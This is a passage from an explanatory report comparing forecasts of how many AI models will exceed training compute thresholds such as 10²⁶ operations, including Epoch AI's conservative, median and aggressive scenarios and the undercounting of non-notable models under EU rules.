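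The simulation's intervals contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023. This is weaker support than a match with unseen data would be, because Kumar and Manning chose the settings using data from 2017 to 2023.

### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run first, then spreads the other models below it. Its scenarios differ in three inputs:

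| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ operations | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Investment differs 33-fold between the lowest and highest scenarios, but the number of models above 10²⁶ differs less than ninefold, even though the other two inputs also raise it. In Epoch AI's sensitivity tests, the total number of models and their distribution by size both mattered more than investment.

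The projected number of models depends on the same choices as a projection of chip sales. A straight line fits the yearly releases from 2010 to 2024 better than an exponential does, but the exponential fits better if the data start in 2000. The conservative scenario extends the straight line, adding three or four models a year, while the median scenario assumes growth of 18% a year.

The conservative path for investment already looks too low. The site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held roughly $24 billion of hardware in March 2026, close to the level at which spending stops in this scenario. A company doesn't have to use a whole site for one training run, but larger sites are already under construction.

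Epoch AI's median scenario, which assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6x a year, reaches 80 models above 10²⁶ operations around the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median. Both forecasts count only notable models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train, and they miss more models as the largest ones move further above a fixed threshold. In May 2025, at least 324 models probably exceeded 10²³ operations, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. If the count missed the same share of models above 10²⁵ in 2028, the median of 165 would correspond to more than 600 models, though the EU's rules would not apply to those offered only outside the EU.
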